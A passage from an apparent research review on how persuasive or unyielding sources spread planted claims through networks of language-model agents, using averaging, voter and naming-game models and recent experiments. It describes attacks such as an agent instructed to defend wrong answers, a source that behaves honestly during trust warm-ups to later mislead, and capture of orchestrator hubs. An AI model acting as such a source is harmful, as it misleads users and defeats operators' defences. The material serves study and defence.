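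A conversation can also affect work unrelated to its topic. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) argued against an agent's position on a controversial subject and then gave it an unrelated web research task. The agent took 96 seconds on average, compared with 61 after a neutral conversation. Web activity rose whether or not the agent had changed its stated position, so a new belief may not be the cause. Agents that had no earlier conversation took 83 seconds, so the difference may come mostly from the neutral conversation making agents faster.

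The same researchers also wrote a stance directly into the prompt. Agents primed to believe a claim ran an average of 3.2 searches, compared with 4.4 for agents primed to disbelieve it. A stated stance can therefore affect later behaviour, but most of these experiments used one small model, gpt-4.1-nano, and the results varied widely from run to run.

### Disposition, internal state or role

Philosophers disagree about whether any of this amounts to belief. On a dispositional account, believing something means being disposed to behave in certain ways across many situations. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives Robert Stalnaker's version, in which believing a claim means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that claim and one's other beliefs were true. Some versions also include dispositions to have conscious experiences, which researchers cannot detect by testing a model's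 answers.

One reply is weak evidence of such a disposition. Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, therefore look for answers that stay consistent across several related questions, and separate these from what a model says under pressure. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 differently worded prompts about each of 500 cases in three fields, including the party game Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. The researchers then tested whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the replies and read as a degree of belief, could predict the rest.

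The predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time for highly capable models, but were much worse for weaker ones. For the best models, a plainly stated probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive value of all the other replies combined. This is a good reason to take private answers seriously, at least from strong models.

Smolin and Wilder also distinguish a model (a set of weights) from an instance (the model together with the text in its context). When they had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the probabilities came from which piece of reasoning the instance had written. On this account, Huang and colleagues' sources changed what groups of ten instances believed, but not what the underlying models believed.

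Others hold that a belief is an internal state. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein say that on this view the state must represent the claim and play the right causal role in the system. They consider it unclear whether the representations inside language models play that role. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like.

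In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, that separated true from false answers to simple questions. They then replayed a scripted conversation in which the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. For questions on that subject, the false answers moved to the "true" side, while answers to basic science questions stayed roughly where they were. A conversation can evidently change a model's internal activity as well as the wording of its replies. But when a script had the model argue both sides of a debate about machine consciousness, the direction flipped each time the model changed sides. The researchers think the model was playing a role, and they doubt that its beliefs had changed.

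Murray Shanahan, one of Lampinen's co-authors, has defended a similar view for years. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that a simple question-answering system does not, properly speaking, have beliefs. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests describing such a system as playing the part of somebody who does. Grace would then be a character who thinks the painter came from Orchies. Shanahan does not rule out machine belief. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) presents the argument as being about how words are used, and ties belief to behaviour. The essay on simulacra also allows that a persistent memory could narrow the gap between playing a role and actually having beliefs.

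A user who asks Grace about the painter gets the wrong town whichever of these accounts is right. The difference between them matters more for predicting Grace's later behavior, because a role may end with the conversation that prompted it, while a settled disposition should also affect how Grace handles other questions and tasks.

### What each kind of evidence can support

Mathematical models of opinion define belief as a number, and so do some simulations with language models. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, store each agent's belief as a probability outside the language model, which only puts it into words. The agents' separate self-reports correlated with the stored values at 0.98 to 0.99. Such results apply to ordinary language models only to the extent that those models' answers follow a similar rule.

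Posts in a community of AI agents show what the agents say publicly. They may miss most of a source's influence on what agents say privately, as in Huang and colleagues' groups, or exaggerate it, as in YS's. Experiments that question agents privately are evidence of what instances will answer while the persuasive text is in their context.

An audit of a public chatbot usually begins with a fresh conversation, but the chatbot may still search the web. If it repeats a planted claim, the claim may have come entirely from a retrieved page. To establish that the model itself has come to hold the claim, a researcher has to show that it gives the same answer with no earlier conversation, saved note or retrieved page in the prompt, and that it did not give that answer before the campaign. Claims about what a persuaded agent will do require testing its actions as well as its answers.

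## When one unyielding source can move a whole network

If we represent each member's opinion as a number, such as the probability it gives to a claim, we only need a rule for how members combine these numbers to calculate how far a single propaganda source moves everyone else. The effect ranges from complete takeover to almost nothing, depending mainly on the source's position in the network and how firmly the other members hold their initial opinions.

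### Repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the simplest such rule in 1974. In each round, every member of the network replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it hears, usually including its own. Each member's weights add up to 1 and stay the same from round to round. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues use this rule as a benchmark for groups of AI agents in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*.

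Suppose members A, B and C give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to the claim that a bridge is unsafe. Each puts a weight of one half on its own opinion and one quarter on each of the other two. After one round their opinions are:

- A: ½ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.3 = 0.675
- B: ½ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.3 = 0.6
- C: ½ × 0.3 + ¼ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.6 = 0.525

The gap between A and C has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.15, and each further round cuts it to a quarter of its size. The average stays at 0.6, so all three soon agree on 0.6. If the weights were unequal, they would still agree, but on a figure closer to the initial opinions of the most influential members.

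### A member that never updates

Now suppose A is a propaganda source that stays at 0.9 regardless of the other opinions in the network. After one round, B and C are at 0.6 and 0.525, as before. Because A has not moved toward them, they rise to 0.66 and 0.64 in the second round. Their average distance from A falls by a quarter each round, from 0.45 at the start to about 0.03 after ten rounds. B and C converge to 0.9 whatever their initial opinions were.

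The same thing happens in any network where the source's influence can reach every member, directly or through others. Suppose opinions had stopped changing while some members were still below the source, and pick a member with the lowest opinion. Its opinion is an average of the opinions it hears, and none of those is lower, so it can stay still only if all of them are equally low. This also holds for the members it hears from, and for the members they hear from, back to one that listens to the source. That member's average includes a higher number, so its opinion must still be rising, which contradicts the assumption that opinions had stopped changing.

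*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) applies this result to networks of AI agents. The paper stresses that the source only has to be persistent and doesn't need competence or a good reputation. The weight that others give the source affects how long the takeover takes. If B and C each gave A a weight of 0.01, their distance from A would take 69 rounds to halve, and most discussions between agents end long before that.

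### Attachment to an initial opinion

Members in DeGroot's rule have no lasting attachment to what they first thought. In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a rule that adds one. In Abedini and colleagues' version, a member's next opinion is

*b*(*t* + 1) = *γs* + (1 − *γ*)[*αb*(*t*) + (1 − *α*)*P*(*t*)]

Here *s* is the member's initial opinion, *b*(*t*) is its current opinion and *P*(*t*) is the weighted average of its peers' opinions. The member's stubbornness, *γ*, is the weight it keeps on its initial opinion in every round. It divides the remaining weight between its current opinion and its peers' average, and *α* is the part that goes to its current opinion.

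When opinions have stopped changing, *b*(*t* + 1) and *b*(*t*) are the same number, *b*. Collecting the terms in *b* on one side gives

*b* = (1 − *ψ*)*s* + *ψP*, where *ψ* = (1 − *γ*)(1 − *α*) / (1 − (1 − *γ*)*α*)

The member's susceptibility, *ψ*, is the effective weight it gives to its peers' opinions rather than its own initial opinion once all opinions have settled. For example, a member that puts a ninth of the weight on its initial opinion and splits the rest equally between its current opinion and its peers' opinions has a susceptibility of 0.8.

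The source now pulls the other members only part of the way to its opinion, because each member's initial opinion counts in the average every round. If B and C have a susceptibility of 0.8 and listen equally to each other and to the source, they settle at about 0.77 and 0.73 instead of 0.9.

### Hub, leaf and fully connected

The source's influence in a larger group can be measured by setting its opinion to 1 and every other member's initial opinion to 0. The final average over all members is then the source's share, the fraction of the group's final opinion that comes from the source. Abedini and colleagues calculate this share for three arrangements of *N* members, including the source. All the benign members have the same susceptibility *ψ*, and the attention share *w* is the fraction of a benign member's peer influence that comes from the source.

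In a star, one central member (the hub) exchanges messages with all the others (the leaves), and the leaves have no contact with one another. If the source is the hub, each leaf hears nobody else and settles at *ψ*. The source's share is therefore

[1 + (*N* − 1)*ψ*] / *N*

In a fully connected network, each benign member hears the source with weight *w* and the other benign members with weight 1 − *w*. All the benign members settle at the same opinion *b*, which satisfies *b* = *ψ*[*w* + (1 − *w*)*b*]. Solving for *b* gives

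*b* = *ψw* / [1 − *ψ*(1 − *w*)], and a share of [1 + (*N* − 1)*b*] / *N*

If the source is a leaf, its influence has to pass through a benign hub. The hub settles at some opinion *c*, and each of the other *N* − 2 leaves settles at *ψc*, because it hears only the hub. Substituting this into the hub's own equation gives

*c* = *ψw* / [1 − *ψ*²(1 − *w*)], and a share of [1 + *c* + (*N* − 2)*ψc*] / *N*

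*ψ* is squared because the other leaves' opinions are discounted twice on their way back to the hub, once at the leaf and once at the hub. The table gives values for a group of ten with a susceptibility of 0.8. The second column assumes that members attend equally to everyone they hear, so *w* is 1/9 for the fully connected network and the leaf.

| Position of the source | Share of the final average | Condition for a majority share |
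|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.82 | susceptibility above 0.44 |
| Fully connected | 0.38 | attention share above 0.20 |
| Leaf | 0.25 | attention share above 0.43 |

A source in a fully connected network therefore needs nearly twice an equal share of attention to dominate the average, and a leaf needs nearly four times as much. A hub has no competition for the leaves' attention, so its success depends only on how susceptible the leaves are.

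These shares include the source's own opinion, which makes up a tenth of the average. Among the benign members alone, the averages are 0.80, 0.31 and 0.17. These averages don't measure the source's reach either. In the fully connected case, each benign member assigns the planted claim a probability of 0.31. If each gives its more probable answer, none will repeat the claim, and the source's reach is zero. The underlying opinions have no tipping point, but if the attention share rose from 0.11 to just over 0.25, every benign member's probability would pass 0.5 and every answer would change.

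### Larger networks

Adding benign members dilutes the source's influence if all members get equal attention. With a hundred members and the same susceptibility, its share falls to about 0.05 in a fully connected network and 0.03 if the source is a leaf. In a large fully connected network, the source has roughly the influence of 1 / (1 − *ψ*) members, five in this example, so doubling the group roughly halves its share. If the source is the hub, its share falls only from 0.82 to 0.80 and never drops below the leaves' susceptibility.

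If a source keeps a fixed share of attention, adding members to a large network no longer dilutes its influence. With an attention share of 0.3, the source contributes about 0.55 of the average in a very large fully connected network and 0.35 as a leaf. To contribute more than half in a very large fully connected network, it needs an attention share above (1 − *ψ*) / *ψ*, where *ψ* is susceptibility. That threshold is 0.25 here, compared with 0.56 for a leaf. If susceptibility is below one half, no attention share is large enough to give the source a majority, even if it is a hub.

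Which of these cases applies depends on how members find one another's text. An agent in a group chat reads every participant's messages, so newcomers reduce the source's share of the agent's attention. Models that search the web may all read the top result, and that page's share of their attention stays about the same whether ten models are searching or a million.

### Tests on six models

Abedini and colleagues tested the equations on groups of four, six and eight agents, one of which was the source. They used six models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2.5 and Ministral-3-14B. The agents answered 100 multiple-choice questions that needed common sense and 100 that asked which software tool suited a request. Each agent first answered alone, then exchanged messages with its neighbours for ten rounds, reporting a probability for every option in each. The source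 had instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer as its own view.

The agents reported probabilities without applying any equation, and the researchers fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen rule to those probabilities afterwards. They measured the fit with R², the proportion of the variation that the rule accounts for, which ranged from 0.85 for Ministral to 0.98 for Gemini. They then fitted the rule to the rounds up to the seventh and used it to forecast the last three, with an R² between 0.77 and 0.97.

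These figures probably overstate how well the rule predicts opinions. The groups usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast that nothing would change after the seventh round might also have scored well. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, avoided this problem by scoring the changes between rounds instead of the opinions. In their experiments, the Friedkin-Johnsen rule had an R² of 0.30 to 0.37 on the runs used to fit it and 0.12 or less on new runs. This suggests that the rule describes where opinions settle better than how they get there. It does not refute Abedini and colleagues' result, because the two studies used different models and tasks.

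The source's position had the predicted effect. Abedini and colleagues measured how often a benign agent switched from the right answer to a wrong one, using only questions that the group got right without the source. In groups of six, this attack success rate averaged 0.65 when the source was the hub, 0.33 when everyone was connected and 0.24 when the source was a leaf. The rate is based on changed answers, so it can't be compared directly with the source's share of an average opinion, but the three positions rank in the same order on both measures. That order held across the model families, even though some models were far easier to mislead than others.

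Increasing the group from four agents to eight generally reduced the source's success rate, but reduced it least when the source was a hub, which also fits the equations. It is less certain that adding agents dilutes a source's influence outside these experiments, since Huang and colleagues' agents gained little from having eight honest peers. A persistent source may keep more than an equal share of the group's attention as the group grows.

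Abedini and colleagues also used prompts to make the benign agents more stubborn or more persuasive. Persuasiveness gave the most consistent protection, and combining the two traits worked best in most models. The researchers treat both traits as ways to lower susceptibility. But a persuasive benign agent also draws its peers' attention away from the source, so the experiment doesn't show which effect provided the protection. Ministral, the smallest model, remained easy to mislead under every prompt.

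### Weighting peers by trust

A stubborn agent resists a propagandist, but it also resists a peer who has found a real mistake. Abedini and colleagues therefore tried instead to reduce the share of attention that other agents give the source. Under their defence, the system's owner scores each agent on questions with known answers and attaches the score to that agent's messages. The other agents are instructed to rank their peers by these scores and follow the most trusted ones, even when the majority disagrees.

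The researchers tried three versions. In the first, the agents answer ten warm-up questions, and each agent's trust is fixed at the square of its accuracy, so an agent that gets 80 per cent right has a trust of 0.64. In the second, every agent starts at 0.5 without a warm-up, and the owner updates the trust scores on a random fifth of the real questions. The third combines the two. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the three positions and both sets of questions.

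| Source's behaviour | Defence | Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defends wrong answers | None | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Always defends wrong answers | Random updates | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Always defends wrong answers | Warm-up | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Honest during warm-up | Warm-up | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
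| Honest during warm-up | Both | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Against a source that always lied, the warm-up worked well for every model. Random updates alone worked for four of the five models but made MiniMax slightly worse. Abedini and colleagues nevertheless describe the improvement as consistent.

The defence backfired when the source behaved honestly during the warm-up, because the agents had instructions to follow trusted peers and the source had become one. The attack's success rate on GPT-OSS-120B, the hardest model to mislead without any defence, rose from 0.09 to 0.95. Later updates undid much of the damage, but for three of the five models the rate was still higher than with no defence. Abedini and colleagues call this a worst case, since a real source would not normally know which questions were the warm-up.

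A more serious limitation is that the combined defence requires the owner to know the right answers to a fifth of the live questions, and to know them for the kind of question the source lies about. A source that answers arithmetic and geography correctly and lies only about one company's products would earn and keep high trust. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that such selective attacks would need more elaborate defences. On a contested political question, there may be no agreed answer to score against. The defence also relies on a single owner who can label every message, and the open web has no such owner. It suits a company that runs a team of agents on tasks it can check.

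### Where groups of models depart from averaging

Both averaging rules make the final opinion depend on the initial ones, but several experiments have found that AI models often don't behave this way. Yazici and colleagues ran groups of twenty agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash for 80 rounds on topics such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work. Prompts gave each agent an initial opinion (for, neutral or against) and told it how much weight to put on its own view. The agents usually came to agree, but DeGroot's rule predicted which of the three opinions they would settle on only 32 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Groups that started out in favour of bitcoin could end up against it, while groups discussing veganism tended to end up in favour whichever side most agents started on.

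Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found a similar pull in networks of thirty agents running Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 that discussed climate change, vaccines and gun control. The researchers fitted a rule that combined an agent's current opinion, its peers' opinions, its initial opinion and a default position that depended only on the model and the topic. Including the default reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88 per cent. The weight on initial opinions never exceeded 0.04, so the Friedkin-Johnsen rule did no better than DeGroot's.

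The two experiments set initial opinions differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Abedini and colleagues' good fit. Probine and colleagues assigned opinions by prompt, as Yazici and colleagues did, so an agent could start far from what its model would normally write. Abedini and colleagues' benign agents started from their own unprompted answers, so their initial opinions were mostly the same as their models' defaults. A rule that anchors agents to their initial opinions would then fit well even if the real pull came from the defaults.

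In the equations, a default acts exactly like a second source that never updates and reaches every member in every round. It protects against propaganda that opposes it and helps propaganda that agrees with it. The formulas for the source's share still hold if *s* stands for the default. Probine and colleagues' fitted weights then imply susceptibilities from 0.01 (Llama on gun control) to 0.49 (Gemma on the same topic). All are below the 0.5 that even a hub needs for a majority share in a very large network.

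That calculation is probably too reassuring. None of the agents was a propaganda source, and an agent instructed to persuade may have more effect than an ordinary peer. Probine and colleagues also warn that the default may partly reflect their prompts or how they measured opinions. And developers have probably trained models to take a consistent line on the topics tested. A model is unlikely to have such a strong default about a little-known company or a minor painter's birthplace, so a source can shift its answers further on those subjects.

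Another limit of averaging is that no member can end up outside the range of the initial opinions. Pokharel and Dantu tested this with groups of three agents that diagnosed diseases from lists of symptoms. Each agent read one neighbour's answer per round for five rounds. With Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above every agent's initial figure in 77 per cent of runs. In one case it rose from 0.60 to 0.93. The same happened in about a quarter of runs with Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b.

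Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden anchor, a position inside each agent that pulls on its opinion and may lie outside the initial range. On new runs, their rule predicted Llama's changes much better than either averaging rule did (an R² of 0.44, against about 0.05). For Qwen it was no better, and for gpt-oss it was far worse, so they concede that the positive result rests on one model. They infer the anchor from the answers and have not found it inside the model. A simpler explanation is that agents treat agreement as extra evidence. Two doctors who independently think a diagnosis 60 per cent likely may reasonably become more confident when they learn that they agree. These agents, however, were copies of one model reading the same symptoms, so their agreement was much weaker evidence. Either way, a group could become more certain of a planted claim than an averaging rule allows.

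Language adds another error. The averaging rules assume that members hear one another's opinions exactly, but agents have to put their opinions into words and interpret each other's. Akbar and colleagues could measure this distortion because they stored each agent's belief as a number outside the model. In groups of highly agreeable agents whose initial opinions averaged 0.50, the agents should have settled at about 0.50. They settled at 0.50 with GPT-5.4 and 0.44 with GPT-5.4-mini, but at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout, because small misreadings in the same direction accumulated over many messages.

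The equations show why attachment to an initial opinion limits this drift. Suppose each member hears every message as 0.02 lower than the sender meant. Without a source, fully agreeable members drift downward indefinitely, while members with a susceptibility of 0.8 stop after a total drift of 0.08. Distortion also keeps the source from bringing agreeable members all the way to its position. If they give it an attention share of 1/9, they settle 0.18 below it, because each round of messages lowers their opinions a little while the source pulls them back up. Akbar and colleagues' agents also matched the Friedkin-Johnsen rule closely when some were stubborn, but the researchers had built a version of the rule into them.

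Mixing different models causes fewer problems than one might expect. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,560 simulations with 48 agents that judged medical statements, such as whether a drug treats asthma. Some groups used one general model, while others mixed it with versions fine-tuned for fields such as medicine or chemistry. The researchers tried to reproduce the level of agreement in each group with simple statistical rules. A rule that used only each agent's current belief scored 73 to 76 per cent on the mixed groups. Adding how common each belief was in the whole population raised the score to about 92 per cent.

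Predicting a particular agent's final belief was harder, and knowing which model the agent ran helped. Some agents in the mixed groups were consistently more influential than others, which matters for propaganda, but these differences explained less than 6 per cent of the variation in influence. Savcisens and colleagues' agents saw only counts of their neighbours' opinions, not arguments. The study therefore supports simple rules for how a group responds to visible majorities, but has little bearing on how it responds to a persuasive source.

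Averaging rules don't reliably predict where a group ends up, especially when the models have a strong default, but they are better at predicting how fast it gets there. In DeGroot's rule, the rate at which disagreement shrinks depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, which is smaller when members listen more widely to one another. In the example with A, B and C it is ¼, so the gap shrank to a quarter of its size each round. For twenty fully connected members that each keep 80 per cent of the weight on their own opinions, it is about 0.79, and disagreement halves about every three rounds. Yazici and colleagues found that measured halving times followed the predicted curve closely, even though the groups were converging on the wrong opinion. The operator of a densely connected group therefore has less time to notice an unyielding source.

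### Central positions in self-formed networks

The prediction with the most direct support is that a central position gives a source an advantage. In some systems, the designer decides which agent is central. Abedini and colleagues note that many agent systems have an orchestrator, a central agent that hands out tasks and collects the results. These systems are star networks with the orchestrator as the hub. A source that gains control of the orchestrator has the strongest position available.

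In other systems, agents choose whom to listen to. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* tracked fabricated claims through such networks and also examined which agents became central. Networks started with four agents and grew over a hundred steps. At each step, one agent wrote a message to persuade another to connect, and the recipient decided how much communication to allow, measured in words, rounds and reasoning effort. Agents that had already attracted a lot of communication were more likely to get further chances to connect. The researchers built this feedback into the procedure to represent limited visibility, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would create it on their own.

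When agents differed only in model strength, the stronger models usually became more central, but assigning the agents different roles could reverse this. Agents prompted to explain an answer or argue for a proposal became more influential than agents prompted to verify or oppose, even when the explainers and advocates ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the verifiers and opponents ran the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. An agent that confidently offers explanations, as a propaganda source is likely to do, can therefore become central without being the most capable.

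The researchers also tried giving less weight to messages from the favoured role to the other role. Accuracy improved modestly when the favoured agents were the less reliable ones and fell when they were more reliable. As with the trust scores, the operator has to know which agents are reliable before adjusting the weights.

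## Thresholds for a persistent minority

The averaging rules treat an opinion as a number that can move by any amount, but a chatbot's answer either repeats a claim or doesn't. If adoption is yes or no, a small difference in how easily members adopt a claim can decide whether it stays with a few of them or spreads across the network. The outcome also depends on whether one contact is enough for a member to adopt the claim and whether the member can later drop it.

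### When one contact is enough

In simple contagion, one contact with an adopter can be enough to convert a member, just as one contact can be enough to catch a cold. The claim's continued spread depends on its reproduction number, *R*, the average number of members each adopter converts. Suppose each adopter's text reaches four members who have not yet adopted the claim, and each adopts it with probability 0.2. Then *R* is 0.8. One adopter leads to 0.8 more on average, who lead to 0.64 more, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 adopters including the first. If the probability is 0.3, *R* is 1.2. The tenth generation then has about six adopters, and the numbers keep growing until few members remain to convert.

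When *R* is below 1, a rumour that somebody starts once dies out, but a propaganda source keeps reintroducing its claim. With an *R* of 0.8, each member the source converts directly leads to about five adopters in total, including that member. The claim's reach then grows in proportion to the source's effort, but its spread never becomes self-sustaining.

Individual members can also differ widely from the average. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) traced which agent infected which as harmful content spread through agents' memories. Among agents infected in the first 30 time steps, 43 per cent infected nobody, while the top fifth accounted for 62 per cent of onward infections. The content was an attack rather than propaganda, but if propaganda spreads as unevenly, a claim could die out several times before it reaches an agent that passes it to many others.

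### When it takes several

In complex contagion, a member adopts a claim only after several of its neighbours have, which changes how much long-range links affect the claim's spread. Suppose a hundred members are arranged in a circle, each connected to the two nearest members on either side. In simple contagion, if one neighbour is always enough to pass on a claim, a claim that starts with one member moves two places in each direction per round and reaches everyone in 25 rounds. Adding one link from that member to the opposite side of the circle cuts this to 13 rounds, because the claim then spreads from two places at once.

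If a member instead needs two adopting neighbours, the claim has to start with two adjacent members. It moves only one place in each direction per round, so it takes 49 rounds. Adding the same link doesn't shorten this, because the member at the far end has only one adopting neighbour until the claim has come almost all the way round. If the link were the only bridge between two separate groups, the claim would never cross. Crossing would take three links: one from each original adopter to the same member on the far side, and one from either adopter to that member's neighbour.

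AI models probably fall somewhere between these cases. In Huang and colleagues' groups, a single source could change an agent's private answer, but agents switched far more often once several peers had. A developer could also impose a threshold, for example by telling a chatbot to repeat a claim only if two websites support it, but a single campaign can meet that threshold by owning both websites.

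### Unyielding members on both sides

In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) point out that in common models of how innovations spread, a member that adopts never switches back. That assumption suits a costly purchase better than an opinion. In the voter model, a randomly chosen member copies the opinion, A or B, of a randomly chosen neighbour at each step, so members can switch back any number of times.

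Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, added members that never change their opinion. In a large, fully connected population, let *a* be the fraction committed to A, *b* the fraction committed to B, and *x* the fraction of all members that currently hold A. Persuadable members move from B to A at a rate of (1 − *x* − *b*)*x* and from A to B at a rate of (*x* − *a*)(1 − *x*). Subtracting the second from the first leaves *a* − (*a* + *b*)*x*, so the two flows balance when

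*x* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The long-run average therefore matches the split among committed members, however many persuadable members there are. If 162 of 1,000 members are committed to A and 18 to B, an average of 90 per cent hold A. If 120 are committed to A and 60 to B, the average is two thirds. If nobody is committed to B, *x* is 1, and a single source eventually converts everyone, as it does under simple averaging.

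If there are few committed members, the share holding A can be far from its average at any given moment. With one on each side, the share is equally likely to be anything from almost none to almost all. The size of these swings depends on the number of committed members and hardly at all on the size of the population. With 32 on each side, the share among persuadable members typically differs from half by about seven percentage points in a population of 1,000, and by about six in a population of a million. This is encouraging for defenders, since a few agents that never give up a true answer could hold back an equally small number of sources in a very large network.

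### The ten per cent threshold

The voter model has no tipping point, because adding sources raises the average gradually. A tipping point appears if members need reinforcement before they switch. In the naming game, a member can hold A, B or both. A speaker voices one of the opinions it holds. If the listener already holds that opinion, both drop the other one. Otherwise, the listener adds it. A listener that holds only B must therefore hear A once to add it and again to drop B. If 5 per cent of members are committed to A and everyone else holds B, the chance of hearing A twice in a row is at first 0.05², or 0.25 per cent.

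Xie and colleagues calculated that a committed minority wins quickly once it exceeds 9.8 per cent of a large, fully connected population. Just below that threshold, about 65 per cent of members go on holding only B, while just above it B disappears. In a finite population, even a smaller minority eventually wins through a chance run of conversations, but the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of members. Above the threshold, each doubling of the population adds only a fixed amount to the wait.

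The 10 per cent threshold depends on these particular rules. In *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015), the threshold fell to about 7 per cent when only the listener updated. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a review, gives a range of 10 to 40 per cent when members differ in how committed they are. In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), where members talked in groups and did not always accept the group's agreement, one committed member out of 327 could convert the rest.

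### Language models in the naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used language models as the players. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents picked a name. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents saw their recent results in the prompt but were not told that they belonged to a population. Groups of 24 agents, choosing among ten letters as names, settled on a shared one, and so did groups of up to 200 in a further test.

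The researchers tested committed minorities using two letters, Q and M. They filled every ordinary agent's memory with successful rounds on one letter, then introduced agents that always played the other.

| Model | Agents in the group | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
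| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. Agents with an empty memory showed no significant preference for either letter, but a preference for M emerged from how they responded to their history. A Llama 3.1 agent that had failed with M and then with Q chose M next 85 per cent of the time, while an agent that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Over many interactions, such differences pull a group toward M and make M harder to dislodge.

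The exact thresholds are less certain than the fact that they vary. Ashery and colleagues ran each test ten times for the other models but only three times for Llama 3, whose agents also had a shorter memory. The minority had to win within 30 rounds in the tests of the other models, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found a similarly wide range of thresholds with smaller open models. Nine models formed a convention and then faced minorities of 10 to 40 per cent. A minority of 20 per cent was enough to overturn the convention for two models, 30 per cent for two and 40 per cent for three. The other two kept their conventions even at 40 per cent. Small changes to the prompt could matter as much as the choice of model. For example, Phi-3 stopped forming conventions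 when its persona appeared as a table instead of a sentence.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the original result might just reflect what the models had read about such experiments. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the strength and direction of the groups' preferences differ between models, which is hard to explain by memory alone. The range of thresholds is also evidence against simple recall, because the best-known experiment on people found a single threshold of about 25 per cent.

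### The rival message and the minority's position

The share of a group needed to change its behaviour may be small for one message and large for another. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used the behaviour of four models to calculate thresholds for many pairs of words in large populations. With a DeepSeek model, a 3 per cent minority could replace one emotion word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63 per cent of the population.

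A minority can sometimes change a population's word with fewer members if it promotes a third word first. In one case with a Qwen model, a direct change needed 17 per cent of the population, but 14 per cent was enough when the minority promoted a third word for a while before switching to its target. If it switched too early, the population kept its original word, and if it switched too late, the population settled on the third one. Flint and colleagues found that this approach lowered the share needed for fewer than one in five changes. Still, a test of an established answer against only one rival could overstate how secure that answer is.

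A minority's position in the network matters here, as it did under averaging. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that chose words with probabilities taken from GPT-4o and three other models. In a network with hubs, the median minority needed was 3 per cent if it occupied the hubs, 16 per cent if it was placed at random and 35 per cent if it had the least connected positions. Most of the hubs' advantage seems to come from speaking more often. The best-connected 2.5 per cent of agents had about 16 per cent of all the connection ends in the network, so a minority in the hubs took part in about as many conversations as a randomly placed minority six times its size.

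The thresholds varied widely around these medians. Populations abandoned some words with no committed agents at all, and kept others until at least 95 per cent of agents were committed to the alternative. Connecting every agent to every other agent generally made conventions harder to overturn with GPT-4o and Phi-4, but made Llama 3.1's preferred words easier to overturn.

All of these populations consisted of copies of one model. In games that mixed models of different strengths, *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found that the stronger model's convention took over. A source that runs on a stronger model than its targets may therefore have an advantage, though those games included no committed agents.

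### Reproduction numbers for false claims

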